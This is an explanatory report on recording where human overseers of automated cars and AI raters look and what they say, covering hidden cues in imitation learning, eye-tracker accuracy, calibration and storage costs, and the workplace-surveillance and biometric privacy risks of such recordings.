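# Recording human overseers' gaze and speech: cost, privacy and workplace surveillance

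## What is recorded from an overseer, and why?

An overseer is a person who watches a learning system at work and can correct, stop or grade it. Two groups are paid to do this: safety drivers, who sit in automated vehicles and take over when needed, and raters, who grade, rank or correct the output of AI systems. Companies use their corrections to improve the systems. A correction shows what the overseer did, but often not what they were reacting to. Recording where overseers look and what they say is one way to find out.

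Suppose an automated car is about to turn right when its safety driver glances at the right-hand mirror, sees a cyclist coming up alongside, and brakes. The car's sensors have missed the cyclist. The braking is an intervention, which means that an overseer takes over from the system, stops it or corrects it. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of remotely driven cars with a safety driver on board, identifies interventions by a press on a pedal or a movement of the steering wheel. A log of that kind would record the brake press but not what caused it. The cyclist is a hidden cue, something the overseer reacted to that is missing from the system's own inputs.

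### How a system learns the wrong reason

The simplest way to learn from people is behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did from sensor readings. If a driver brakes hard for a cyclist who doesn't appear in the log, training will tie the braking to whatever else is in the images, such as a parked van or wet asphalt.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the general problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road it fails, because the light never comes on until something has already braked. A low error on recorded data gives no warning of this. They cite another team's results from a driving simulator, where networks that received the car's own recent path predicted held-out driving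 better than networks without it, and then drove worse, with 6.49 collisions against 3.38 on the same measure.

In the dashboard example the true cause of the braking is at least somewhere in the picture. With a hidden cue it is not, and more data of the same kind may not help. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a close parallel to the mirror case: drones film highway traffic from above, and a system tries to learn from the footage when to accelerate. Human drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone cannot see. In a toy version every quantity is 0 or 1. Z is the visible traffic situation, L the tail light, X the driver's action, Y the reward, and U a fair coin toss independent of Z:

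L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ (not L), Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Substituting the second equation into the third gives Y = 1, so the human driver always earns the full reward. Substituting the first into the second gives X = not U, so in the footage the driver's actions look like coin tosses regardless of the traffic. A system that copies this pattern acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. No other rule based on Z alone does better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that copying works when the learner sees everything the expert acted on and no further hidden factor links the action to the outcome.

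There are other possible remedies besides recording the overseer. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) presents a method that infers something about the missing factor from the history of the learner's observations, and it outperformed earlier methods in simulated control tasks. But the method needs the missing factor to have left traces in that history, and a cyclist whom no sensor detected may leave none.

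### What a look or a spoken reason can add

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They chose gaze because people move their eyes anyway, whereas asking the expert for a reason at every moment would be too expensive. They turned each gaze point into a soft-edged spot on the matching image and added fainter, wider spots from the frames just before and after. During training, they penalized the network when its internal activity strayed from this map. The improvement over plain behavioral cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in the games and 76% larger in the driving simulator. The trained system needs no gaze data to run.

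This is good evidence that gaze can steer a network toward the right cause when the cause is in the image. It has little bearing on the mirror case, because a map laid over an image can't highlight a cyclist who isn't in it. Gaze has a more modest use in that case. The record would show that the driver looked at the right-hand mirror just before braking, and engineers could then keep the event out of the training data or look for a gap in the car's sensor coverage. That use is plausible, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test it. They also concede that experts sometimes look at things that are irrelevant to the decision.

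An overseer giving a reason aloud can name the cyclist, and can also mention cues that involve no glance, such as a car horn. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a learner that cannot hear car horns, and a driver who brakes at the sound of one may never move their eyes.

Tesla already asks private customers who use Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, why they take over from it. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, an update in late April 2026 made drivers answer a prompt after every takeover, either by tapping Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical or by recording a voice note. None of the four labels would identify a cyclist as the reason. A voice note could, but drivers can also clear the prompt with an empty one, and several reported tapping an option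 at random to dismiss it.

### The streams in a recording

A full recording may contain six streams.

| Stream | What it holds | What it adds in the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|
| Eye video | Camera images of the eyes or face | The raw material for estimating gaze, and a way to recheck a doubtful estimate |
| Gaze data | A time series of estimated points of regard | The direction and timing of the glance |
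| Pupil size | The width of the pupil over time | A hint of sudden effort or alarm, blurred by changes in light |
| Scene video | The view in front of the overseer, or a rater's screen | The object at the point of regard: the mirror, perhaps with the cyclist in it |
| Audio | The overseer's voice and surrounding sound | A spoken reason, or a horn from outside |
| Transcript | The speech as text, with times | A searchable reason that software can match to the brake press |

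Researchers usually record several kinds of data together. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) introduces a dataset from real urban traffic that synchronizes images of the driver's face, images of the scene and eye-tracker readings. Synchronization matters because a half-second clock error could make a glance appear to come after the braking it prompted.

Analysts identify what a person is looking at by assigning their gaze to an area of interest, a labeled region or object such as a mirror or a pedestrian. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures how long drivers look at the wing mirrors between a request to take over and the end of the lane change that follows. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses ordinary face images to identify which object on the road has the driver's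 attention. It covers only targets in the forward view, so it would miss a cyclist visible only in a mirror.

Eyes rest briefly on one place (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain that gaze carries so much information because the eye sees sharply only at its center, so people have to look directly at whatever information they urgently need.

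A tracker records these movements as separate estimates, and the sampling rate is the number of estimates per second. At 50 a second, a glance of three tenths of a second produces 15 estimates. At 5 a second, it produces one or two, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise. The tracker also needs calibration, in which the person looks at several known points and the software matches each eye image to a direction. Accuracy is the average angle, in degrees, between the person's actual gaze and the tracker's estimate, and it varies with the device and its price. If the error is large enough, the tracker records the glance at the mirror as a glance at the side window.

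Even a perfect eye tracker shows only where and when a person looked, not what information they took in. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit of fixation data, citing earlier research. In the paper's own experiment, sixteen people moved cutlery from place to place, with their own hands or through various robot grippers, controllers and headsets. Some devices drew their gaze away from the cutlery and its destination and toward the hand or gripper, and systems trained on that gaze sometimes did worse than systems trained without gaze data. A safety driver who keeps checking the car's display could produce a similarly misleading gaze record.

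### Where overseers work

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates tests of automated cars on the state's public roads. Its *Order to Adopt* defines the test driver as a licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and can take over immediately at any time.

The daily routine is more monotonous than the definition suggests. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, described Uber's operation in Tempe, Arizona, after one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian there in 2018. Uber's center had 40 test vehicles, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The operator in the crash had completed the designated 11.2-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber capped driving time at ten hours. Each operator had a tablet to interact with the driving system, and the car had one camera facing the road and another facing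 the operator.

Official reports will not supply what a company's log leaves out. California used to require companies to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the new rule limits this requirement to takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably, so there may be no record outside the company when a driver brakes as a precaution.

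Raters work at a computer, in an office or at home, and typically score an output or choose the better of two. They often rely on outside knowledge that their verdicts don't record. Suppose a rater looks up a drug dose in another browser tab and then rejects the answer that got it wrong. The system in training receives only the two answers and the verdict, so if the rejected answer was also longer, the system may learn to give shorter answers. A recording of the rater's gaze and screen would show the lookup. The 2021 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues suggests that gaze might help explain why a person gives a particular evaluation, though it reports no test of the idea. Software can estimate gaze from an ordinary webcam, so a rater may already have the necessary camera. In a home, that camera also records the room and anyone who walks through it.

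### Training the system and judging the worker

A record detailed enough to show what an overseer noticed is also a detailed record of a person at work. The glance at the mirror lasts a fraction of a second and nobody knows beforehand when it will come, so the equipment has to run through the whole shift. If the company keeps everything, the files also include each look at a phone and each remark about a supervisor. Coarser measurement would not easily avoid this, because the precision needed to tell a look at the mirror from a look at the window also distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone on the console. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB could tell from the inward-facing video that the operator was looking down until about one second before the impact.

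A company may record overseers to train a system, in which case their conduct matters only as a clue to what was happening on the road or on the screen. Or it may record them to judge their conduct. Uber, for example, told the NTSB that managers spot-checked the inward-facing video to see whether operators followed company rules, although investigators concluded that the company rarely made these checks.

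One car can serve both purposes. Tesla uses drivers' voice notes to improve the driving system and a cabin camera to check the driver. Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes escalating warnings for inattention and a week's suspension of the feature after five "strikeouts", which are shutdowns of the system for the rest of a trip. The driver cannot turn this monitoring off.

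Secondary use means using a recording for a purpose, such as discipline, other than the one it was made for. Uber's spot-checks were not secondary use, because the company had installed the inward-facing camera to monitor operators. Training a gaze model on the same video would have been secondary use, even though it might have troubled the operators less.

According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to record how they use their computers, so that AI agents could learn to do office tasks. The company said it would not use the data in performance reviews, but Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports deep concern among staff. It also quotes a memo in which the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, foresees agents doing most of the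 work while employees "direct, review and help them improve", which would make the employees overseers.

Meta's assurance limits what managers may do with the data but doesn't make the data any less detailed. The driver who braked for the cyclist is in the same position, because the half second of recording that shows an engineer a blind spot in the car's sensors could also show a supervisor with access to it that the driver had looked away from the road.

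## What do equipment, calibration and data handling cost?

Hardware is the easiest expense to price. A rater's laptop usually has a webcam that can estimate gaze, while tracking glasses for a safety driver cost more than €6,000. A company also pays for the minutes overseers spend calibrating, for storage, and for people to work out what a driver was looking at in a few seconds of video. The value of the recordings depends mainly on their accuracy, because a gaze record that can't distinguish the mirror from the side window won't help anyone identify a cyclist the driver was looking at.

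### Prices and measured accuracy

Most research eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and film the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea. The pupil shifts relative to the reflection as the eye turns, and software uses this shift to calculate the direction of gaze. Researchers often compare other trackers against one such device, the desktop EyeLink 1000 Plus. *The effect of pupil size on data quality in head-mounted eye trackers* (Salari, Niehorster and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four head-worn trackers. Participants rested their chins on a support and looked at a target on a screen that alternated between white and black. The EyeLink's average error was 0.3° when the screen was white and 0.9° when it was black. The device takes up to 2,000 samples a second, and its maker quotes prices on request. SR Research's *EyeLink 1000 Plus User Manual* (2017) specifies indoor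 use only, so the device could be used in an office of raters but not in a fleet of cars.

An eye tracker can be much less accurate in use than its manufacturer states. In *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon for Gaze Fixation*, Alecka, Serpa and colleagues (2026) tested another screen-based research tracker, the Tobii Pro Fusion, on 46 people in their early twenties. Tobii states an error of 0.3° under optimal conditions, but the researchers measured 1.23°.

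The same people also wore the Neon, glasses made by the Berlin company Pupil Labs. Two infrared cameras in the frame film the eyes 200 times a second, a third camera films the view ahead, and a neural network estimates gaze directly from the eye images. The Neon's average error was 1.41°, close to the 1.3° that *Neon Accuracy Test Report* (Baumann and Dierkes, 2023) gives for the company's own test. Salari and colleagues also measured about 1.4°. This is the best-supported figure of any device here for outdoor work, although both independent tests took place indoors with the wearer's head on a rest.

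Pupil Labs' *Neon* product page listed the eye-tracking glasses from €6,250 in late November 2026, or €5,515 for academic buyers. Glasses for drivers who need vision correction cost more. In 2024 Pupil Labs' *Shop Neon* page listed a frame with a kit of prescription lenses at €2,000, compared with €500 for a plain frame. The lenses ran from −3 to +3 diopters, so a very shortsighted driver would need contact lenses.

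Headsets and in-car cameras have narrower uses. University at Buffalo's *Physiological Sensing Equipment* page lists a Varjo XR-3 headset that, according to its specifications, tracks the eyes 200 times a second with an error below one degree. A headset puts screens in front of the eyes, so it suits a simulator or a remote operator better than someone at the wheel. If a car already has a camera for watching the driver, such as Tesla's cabin camera, there is no extra camera to buy. These cameras are designed to detect inattention, which requires less precision than telling whether a driver glanced at a mirror or the window beside it, so a company would have to test gaze software at that camera position before relying on it.

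Raters have cheaper options, such as the Tobii Eye Tracker 5, a small tracker that gamers use with a monitor. Tobii listed it at €279 in April 2025, and a year later Aerosoft's shop page *Tobii Eye Tracker 5* listed it at €252 before tax. Analysing glances requires more accuracy than playing a game, so an employer would need to measure the tracker's accuracy first.

Ordinary webcams are cheaper still, and they are improving. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested their company's webcam software, Chiasm, on 505 people at their own computers. Just after calibration, the average error was 2.39 cm on the screen, or about 2.3° at a distance of 60 cm. The free program WebGazer, tested on another 101 people, was off by 4.51 cm, or about 4.3°. The two researchers own shares in Chiasm and the company paid for the study, so it is more cautious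 to expect the 3° to 4.5° that Lau and Kasneci (2026) give as typical in *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, a review of 40 studies, at 12 to 30 samples a second. Better hardware helps somewhat, and *EasyEyes* (2025) cites a result of 1.5° with an external high-resolution webcam.

Webcams are attractive because they allow studies with many more people. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports one experiment in two versions, a supervised one in a laboratory with 16 people and an unsupervised one online with 1,276.

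| Device class | Example | Posted price | Samples per second | Average error | Source of the error figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop research tracker | EyeLink 1000 Plus | On request | Up to 2,000 | 0.3° on white, 0.9° on black | Salari and colleagues |
| Desktop research tracker | Tobii Pro Fusion | On request | 250 in the test | 1.2° | Alecka and colleagues |
| Wearable glasses | Neon | From €6,250 | 200 | 1.4° | Salari and colleagues; Alecka and colleagues |
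| Consumer screen tracker | Tobii Eye Tracker 5 | About €280 | – | – | – |
| Headset | Varjo XR-3 | – | 200 | Below 1°, untested | University at Buffalo |
| In-car driver camera | Tesla cabin camera | Part of the car | – | – | – |
| Webcam | Chiasm software | No extra hardware | 30 | 2.3° | Belopolsky and Perdreau |
| Webcam | WebGazer software | Free | 12 to 30 for webcams generally | 4.3° | Belopolsky and Perdreau |

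Inaccuracy is a bigger problem for webcam eye tracking than a low sampling rate. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, explain that capturing the full speed profile of an eye movement takes about 148 samples a second, but cite simulations in which 31 were enough to show that readers dwell longer on rare words than on common ones. At 30 samples a second, a webcam gives nine estimates of gaze position during a glance of 0.3 seconds, but averaging them doesn't reduce the error if all nine are four degrees off in the same direction.

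### From degrees to meters and letters

An angular error turns into a distance by simple trigonometry:

error = distance × tan(angle)

The same tracker is therefore precise about near things and vague about far ones.

| Average error | Text on a screen at 60 cm | Mirror at 1.2 m | Road at 10 m | Road at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.5 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.09 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.4° | 1.5 cm | 2.9 cm | 0.24 m | 0.98 m |
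| 2.3° | 2.4 cm | 4.8 cm | 0.40 m | 1.6 m |
| 4° | 4.2 cm | 8.4 cm | 0.70 m | 2.8 m |

Pupil Labs advises buyers to compare an eye tracker's accuracy with the apparent size and spacing of the possible targets. If software assigns each glance to the nearest target, a workable rule is that the error should be less than half the distance between neighboring targets.

A car at 50 km/h covers 40 m in about three seconds, so a hazard at that distance already matters to a safety driver. With an error of 0.5°, an analyst could usually tell which of two pedestrians standing a meter apart at that distance the driver was looking at. At 1.4° the analyst could not reliably tell which of the two it was, but could still separate a pedestrian at the curb from a car in the middle of the next lane. At 4° the estimate could fall on that car when the driver was looking at the pedestrian, but the analyst could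 still tell the left side of a wide street from the right, or the road from the dashboard. These errors are averages, and many individual glances will be further off.

No device in the table has shown 0.5° accuracy on the road, so a realistic error for a safety driver is 1.4° or worse. That may be accurate enough for the cyclist in the mirror. A wing mirror 20 cm wide and 1.2 m from the driver's eyes spans about 9.5°. An error of 1.4° at that distance is 2.9 cm, so the tracker would still place most glances at the mirror on the glass. Identifying which object in the mirror drew the glance would be harder, because the reflected street is compressed into those 9.5°.

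Tracking gaze on a rater's screen text requires more accuracy than tracking it on a mirror. Serrano-Carot and colleagues give the example of 20-point type viewed from 60 cm, in which each letter spans about 0.34°. An error of 0.5° covers 1.4 letters, so the estimate usually lands on the right word. The 4.17° error that WebGazer's developers reported covers more than 12 letters. If lines are half a centimeter apart, a vertical error of 2.4 cm spans nearly five of them.

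Larger type would help only to a limited extent. The same researchers calculated that WebGazer would need letters 3° wide to locate gaze to within 1.4 letters. A large screen would then fit 18 characters on a line, too few for grading long answers.

They also recorded 42 readers with an EyeLink and a better webcam system at the same time, in 60-point type. The software detected a quarter fewer fixations in the webcam data than in the EyeLink data. It also classed the words under study as skipped on first reading in 53 to 54% of cases with the webcam, compared with 18 to 22% with the EyeLink. A webcam could probably show which of two side-by-side answers a rater was looking at, but it could not show that the rater failed to read a sentence containing the wrong drug dose. A supervisor who trusted the data might wrongly conclude that the rater had skipped that sentence.

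### How calibration works

The person first settles into position, and the software checks that the camera can see their eyes. The person then looks at a series of targets, usually five to sixteen, which appear one at a time at known places on the screen. In the Chiasm study, each of nine targets stayed on the screen for 3.1 seconds. The software ignored the first 0.8 seconds, to give the eye time to reach the target and settle, and used the rest to fit a function from eye images to screen positions.

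Validation is a second round of looking at known targets. The software estimates gaze with the function it fitted during calibration, and the average distance between estimate and target gives the accuracy. If the error is too large, the person starts again. Alecka and colleagues repeated the procedure whenever the Tobii tracker's average error exceeded 0.5°. Sauter's *Independent Comparative Evaluation of the Pupil Neon* sets out a stricter plan for the EyeLink, which uses 13 points, allows an average error of at most 0.5° and no more than 1° at any single point, and excludes anyone who fails more than ten times.

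Calibrating on nine targets at 3.1 seconds each takes 28 seconds, and validation doubles that. A smooth calibration therefore takes about a minute, but instructions, adjustments and failed attempts can easily extend it to three.

Pupil Labs advertises the Neon as needing no calibration, but both independent tests corrected its offset. To do this, the wearer looks at one target and an operator shifts the estimated gaze point onto it, which takes very little time. Baumann and Dierkes found that the correction lowered the error from 1.8° to 1.3°, an improvement of 35 cm at a distance of 40 m.

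Drivers look at a much wider area than people at a monitor. Kothari, Yang and colleagues (2019) tracked people while they walked, played catch and made tea. In *Gaze-in-wild*, they note that error stays low near the calibrated region and grows with distance from it. If a driver calibrates on a chart in front of the car, the data may be good for the road ahead but poor for the right-hand mirror. Adding targets on the mirrors and dashboard should help. This may be less of a problem for the Neon, since Alecka and colleagues found that its error was much the same all over the screen, but a screen covers far less of the view than a windshield and two mirrors.

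Accuracy declines after calibration. In the Chiasm study, the average error rose from 2.39 cm to 3.18 cm in the next test. The researchers attribute this rise mainly to a change from pulsating targets to still ones, which hold the eye less well. After participants played a shooting game for three minutes and moved their heads, the error reached 3.77 cm, or about 3.6°. Laboratory equipment also needs rechecking. In *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies* (2026), 18 participants, about a third of the sample, failed an automatic drift check and had to revalidate before continuing. Serrano-Carot and colleagues recalibrated after every 15 sentences. A safety driver can't look at calibration targets while supervising a moving car, so recalibration has to wait for a stop.

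Changing light adds an error that recalibration at stops will not fix. When the pupil widens or narrows, its apparent center moves in the camera image, and the tracker records a shift of gaze although the eye has not turned. Salari and colleagues measured this by switching a screen between white and black while people looked at a fixed spot. The false shift averaged 0.94° for the Neon and 3.46° for the Pupil Core, an older model from the same company. At 40 m, these errors equal 0.66 m and 2.4 m. They advise calibrating in light similar to that of the recording, which is easy in an office but hard in a car, which may pass from sunlight into an underpass and out again within a minute. The experiment used two extremes of pupil size, though, so the usual error on a cloudy afternoon should be smaller.

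### Missing data and people who are hard to track

Glasses are among the most common causes of poor data. In the Chiasm study, the average error rose from 2.90 cm at the start to 4.95 cm at the end for people with glasses, and from 2.36 cm to 3.73 cm for the others. Error was also smaller for people whose eyes were open wider. Age and region of residence made no reliable difference. Even with three attempts, 9% of participants did not meet the calibration standard, a maximum error of 3 cm.

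Alecka and colleagues list Tobii's optimal conditions for the Fusion, which include steady room lighting and limited sunlight, and exclude heavy eye makeup, very large or small pupils, earlier eye surgery, cataracts, a squint and drooping eyelids. Pupil Labs says that the Neon works in bright sun and with makeup. Alecka and colleagues did not test either claim, but they found gaps in the Neon's data at every target position.

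Researchers usually deal with such problems by dropping participants. *Eye-Tracking and Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2026 review, notes that several studies excluded 10 to 25% of their initial sample because of recording faults or failed calibration. Lau and Kasneci pass on advice to recruit about 20% more people than a webcam study needs. The exclusion rate can vary widely within one project. *Calendar Horizon as a Boundary Affordance* (2026), which used a Tobii screen tracker to study scheduling software, excluded 26 of 131 students for poor data, including 18 of 52 in the first experiment but only 1 of 42 in the second.

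An employer can't replace a fifth of its safety drivers because their eyes are hard to track. If it keeps them on the road without usable gaze data, the dataset reflects the habits of the drivers whose eyes can be tracked. Drivers who refuse to take part could skew it further. Published accuracy figures have a similar bias. Serrano-Carot and colleagues turned away people with glasses, and Alecka and colleagues admitted only people who could see well enough without correction or with contact lenses.

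Even people who are easy to track have gaps in their records, and the gaps may not be random. *Distribution of Globe Excursions Within the Orbits Monitored by Eye Tracking Glasses* (2025) shows a man wearing Tobii glasses that lost tracking when he looked 25° downward, because his upper eyelid covered part of the pupil. Drivers also look down to read a tablet on the console or a phone in the lap. Ordinary video recorded the operator in the Tempe crash looking down this way, but a gaze record alone might have had a gap there.

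### A laboratory protocol from 2019

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), an early dataset, shows what it takes to keep gaze error low over hours of recording. The researchers recorded four amateur players on 20 Atari games with an EyeLink 1000 eye tracker at 1,000 samples a second. Each session began with a 16-point calibration. When players looked at the same points again at the end, the error averaged 0.40° over 471 sessions, or about half a centimeter on the screen. Sessions normally lasted 15 minutes, and players then had to rest for at least as long.

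The game also paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. If a player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60. The researchers gave three reasons for this. First, people take roughly a quarter of a second to react, so in a continuous game the recorded action belongs to an earlier image. In one Breakout example, the player moved the paddle 287 milliseconds after it was needed, and by then the ball was gone. A model trained on that record would match the move with the wrong image. Second, pausing reduced fatigue and hasty mistakes. Third, it gave players time to make all the eye movements a difficult moment required, so those moments could be identified from the record.

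The recordings covered 117 hours of play and yielded 329 million usable gaze samples. At 1,000 samples a second, 117 hours should give about 421 million, so about 22% were missing or unusable even under these conditions. On the same schedule of play and rest, an eight-hour shift would produce at most four hours of data.

In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) object to methods that pause a game to record gaze, because a moving vehicle such as a drone cannot be paused. They recorded 200 flights, without pauses, in which a person steered a simulated drone through a forest toward a truck while a tracker attached to the screen recorded their gaze. They argue that recording gaze costs almost nothing extra when someone is already steering a robot remotely. That is fair for one person sitting still at a desk after an eight-point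 calibration, but it leaves out the cost of handling the data, which a fleet operator could not ignore.

A company could also, in principle, cut recording costs by recording a few drivers and predicting the gaze of the others. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran and Short, 2020) describes game-playing systems trained on gaze maps predicted by a network that had learned from real human gaze. The saving disappears for hidden cues, because the car's images contain nothing from which a network could predict a glance at a cyclist the sensors missed.

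### One fleet for one year

Suppose a company employs 100 safety drivers for 2,000 hours a year each and records every hour. That makes 200,000 hours, or 25,000 eight-hour shifts. Each driver calibrates three times per shift, at the start and after two breaks, for three minutes each time.

| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 9 minutes per shift | 3,750 paid hours |
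| Gaze data | 200 samples a second, 32 bytes each | 4.6 TB |
| Audio | 16,000 samples a second, 16 bits each, one channel | 23 TB |
| Scene video | 5 megabits a second | 450 TB |

Calibration takes almost as many hours as two drivers work in a year, which costs €112,500 at an assumed €30 an hour, including overhead. The Neon's single-point correction, at one minute per shift, would cut the time to about 417 hours.

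Scene video makes up 94% of the 478 TB. If we also assume that cloud storage costs €20 per terabyte per month, keeping the whole collection for a year costs about €115,000, and a backup copy doubles that. The company could save most of this if its cars already store video from a forward camera, but it would then have to match each driver's gaze to that camera's view.

Eye video is missing from the table because its size depends heavily on compression. The Neon's two eye cameras each produce 200 images a second, at 192 by 192 pixels. At one byte per pixel, a year of uncompressed eye video would take 10.6 petabytes, over twenty times as much as everything else combined. A company that deletes the eye video avoids the cost of storing it but can no longer recheck a doubtful gaze estimate.

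Buying every driver a pair of Neon glasses would cost €625,000 at list price. Sharing glasses would cut this considerably in an operation like Uber's, which had about six operators per car. If each driver has a pair and the glasses last three years, equipment, calibration and storage together cost about €2.20 per recorded hour, or roughly 7% of the assumed labor cost. A company already paying people to sit in its test cars could afford that. The figure doesn't yet include paying anyone to look at the data.

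### Matching clocks, scenes and words

Each device timestamps its data with its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. If two clocks' rates differ by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for cheap hardware, they will drift 0.58 seconds apart over an eight-hour shift, enough to reverse the recorded order of a glance and a brake press. Researchers correct for this by giving the devices a common time reference. Serrano-Carot and colleagues sent the webcam system's time to the EyeLink computer at the start and again every five sentences. Sauter plans to send a signal to both trackers at each event in the experiment.

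Webcams add a further delay that shared clocks don't remove. According to Lau and Kasneci, webcam gaze estimates can lag about 300 milliseconds behind those of infrared trackers, and effects in webcam studies have appeared 200 to 700 milliseconds late. Such a delay does little harm when recording a rater who reads for half a minute before choosing an answer. It matters more when recording someone who oversees a car, which at 50 km/h travels more than four meters in 300 milliseconds.

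Researchers must then identify what the person was looking at. Tracking glasses give the gaze position in video from a camera that moves with the wearer's head, so the same mirror appears in different places as the head moves. In a laboratory, known markers solve this problem. Salari and colleagues placed four green dots at the corners of the monitor and used software to locate them in the video, but they still had to adjust the detection settings by hand for each tracker and participant. For the Neon, Alecka and colleagues used a Pupil Labs tool that maps gaze onto a fixed reference image. The same approach could work for a dashboard or a mirror's frame, which look much the same all day, but not for traffic.

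For traffic, the software has to detect the objects in each frame and assign gaze to one of them. If its detector resembles the one in the car, it may also miss the cyclist in the scene video. The glasses film from the driver's viewpoint, so a person who watches the clip may spot the cyclist in the mirror. Measuring head direction with a motion sensor cannot easily replace the video. The sensor that Kothari and colleagues used drifted by 0.021° a second on average, which would exceed a degree within a minute if the error kept growing in one direction.

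The problem is milder on a rater's screen, but a gaze point still doesn't show what the rater was looking at unless the record includes how far they had scrolled.

Labeling eye movements by hand is slow, and people disagree about the results. In a study by Kothari and colleagues, trained coders marked about two and a quarter hours of recordings as fixations, jumps to a new place, or pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving object. The coders' agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Software trained on their labels reached about 90% of human performance on fixations and jumps but only 60% on pursuit. This weakness matters for driving, where the eyes often follow a cyclist or a car.

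At fleet scale, labeling all the video by hand is impractical. Someone who worked as fast as the video played would need 200,000 hours a year, as many as the drivers. Labeling only interventions is more realistic. If a driver intervenes once every two hours and an analyst spends five minutes on each case, the work takes 8,333 hours a year, or about €250,000 at the same €30 an hour. That is more than the cost of calibration and storage combined.

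Speech recognition software can transcribe the audio with little labor, but analysts need a timestamp for each word to connect a remark with a brake press. Road noise and half-finished sentences will cause errors. If drivers speak 5% of the time, they produce 10,000 hours of speech a year. Transcribing that by hand would take 40,000 hours, at four hours of work per hour of speech, so people can check only the passages around interventions.

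### Saving only the moments around an intervention

A company can cut storage by keeping only a short recording of each intervention. The recorder holds the latest half minute in memory and continually overwrites it until the driver brakes or turns the wheel, which triggers a save. The clip should continue for some seconds afterward, because a driver who brakes for a cyclist will probably explain why only after braking. If each clip covers the 20 seconds before the intervention and the 10 seconds after it, 100,000 interventions produce 833 hours of recordings, which take up about 2 TB instead of 478 TB. The company still has to buy the glasses and pay for calibration, because the recorder runs all shift.

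The company loses the record of ordinary driving, and without it the clips are hard to interpret. Suppose drivers looked at the right-hand mirror shortly before 600 out of 1,000 interventions during right turns. Drivers also check that mirror on uneventful right turns, but the clips alone can't show how often. If they do so in 600 out of 1,000 of those turns, the glances are no evidence of why they intervened. If they do so in only 200, a mirror glance is three times as common before an intervention, and engineers have reason to examine the car's view of that side.

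The discarded hours would also have contained cases in which a driver saw a cyclist in the mirror and let the car continue because it was already slowing down. A system trained without such examples could learn to brake whenever a driver looks to the right. Training methods that use gaze to guide a network also need recordings of ordinary driving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded whole stretches of play and driving, including the periods when nothing went wrong.

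A random sample of ordinary driving would restore the comparison at modest cost. For each intervention, the company could save four uneventful half-minute clips, matched by type of maneuver and time of day. That would make about 4,200 hours and 10 TB in all, only 2% of the year's total. Analysts would have to judge five times as many clips, unless software can do the simpler job of counting mirror glances in the uneventful ones. Engineers would also have to choose the sampling rule in advance. If they match clips only by maneuver and later suspect that the weather mattered, they may find too few rainy right turns in the clips they kept.

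## What can gaze and voice recordings reveal about a person?

Eye movements and voices differ from person to person, so software can recognize someone from a recording of either, even after a company has removed their name. The recordings also contain signs of tiredness, illness and other traits, but these are much harder to detect reliably in any one person.

An employer has little need to identify its own drivers from gaze or voice recordings, because the schedule shows who was in which car. Identification matters once recordings leave the company, for instance if it sends clips to a contractor or publishes a dataset without names. Health information is a concern inside the company too, since managers can decide who keeps driving and often don't know which drivers have a neurological disease.

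### How software recognizes people by their eye movements

Everyone's eyes alternate between fixations and saccades, but the timing, size and speed of these movements vary from person to person. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics*, list average fixation duration, average saccade size and peak saccade speed among the features that earlier recognition systems compared. Newer systems use a neural network to find the distinctive patterns.

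Lohr and Komogortsev (2022), in *Eye Know You Too*, trained such a network on recordings of 263 college-age people. The software converts gaze positions into horizontal and vertical speeds and cuts them into five-second pieces. The network turns each piece into a signature of 128 numbers. During training it adjusts until signatures from the same person lie close together and those from different people lie far apart. It can then compare recordings of people it has never encountered. For two signatures a and b, the software calculates

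similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

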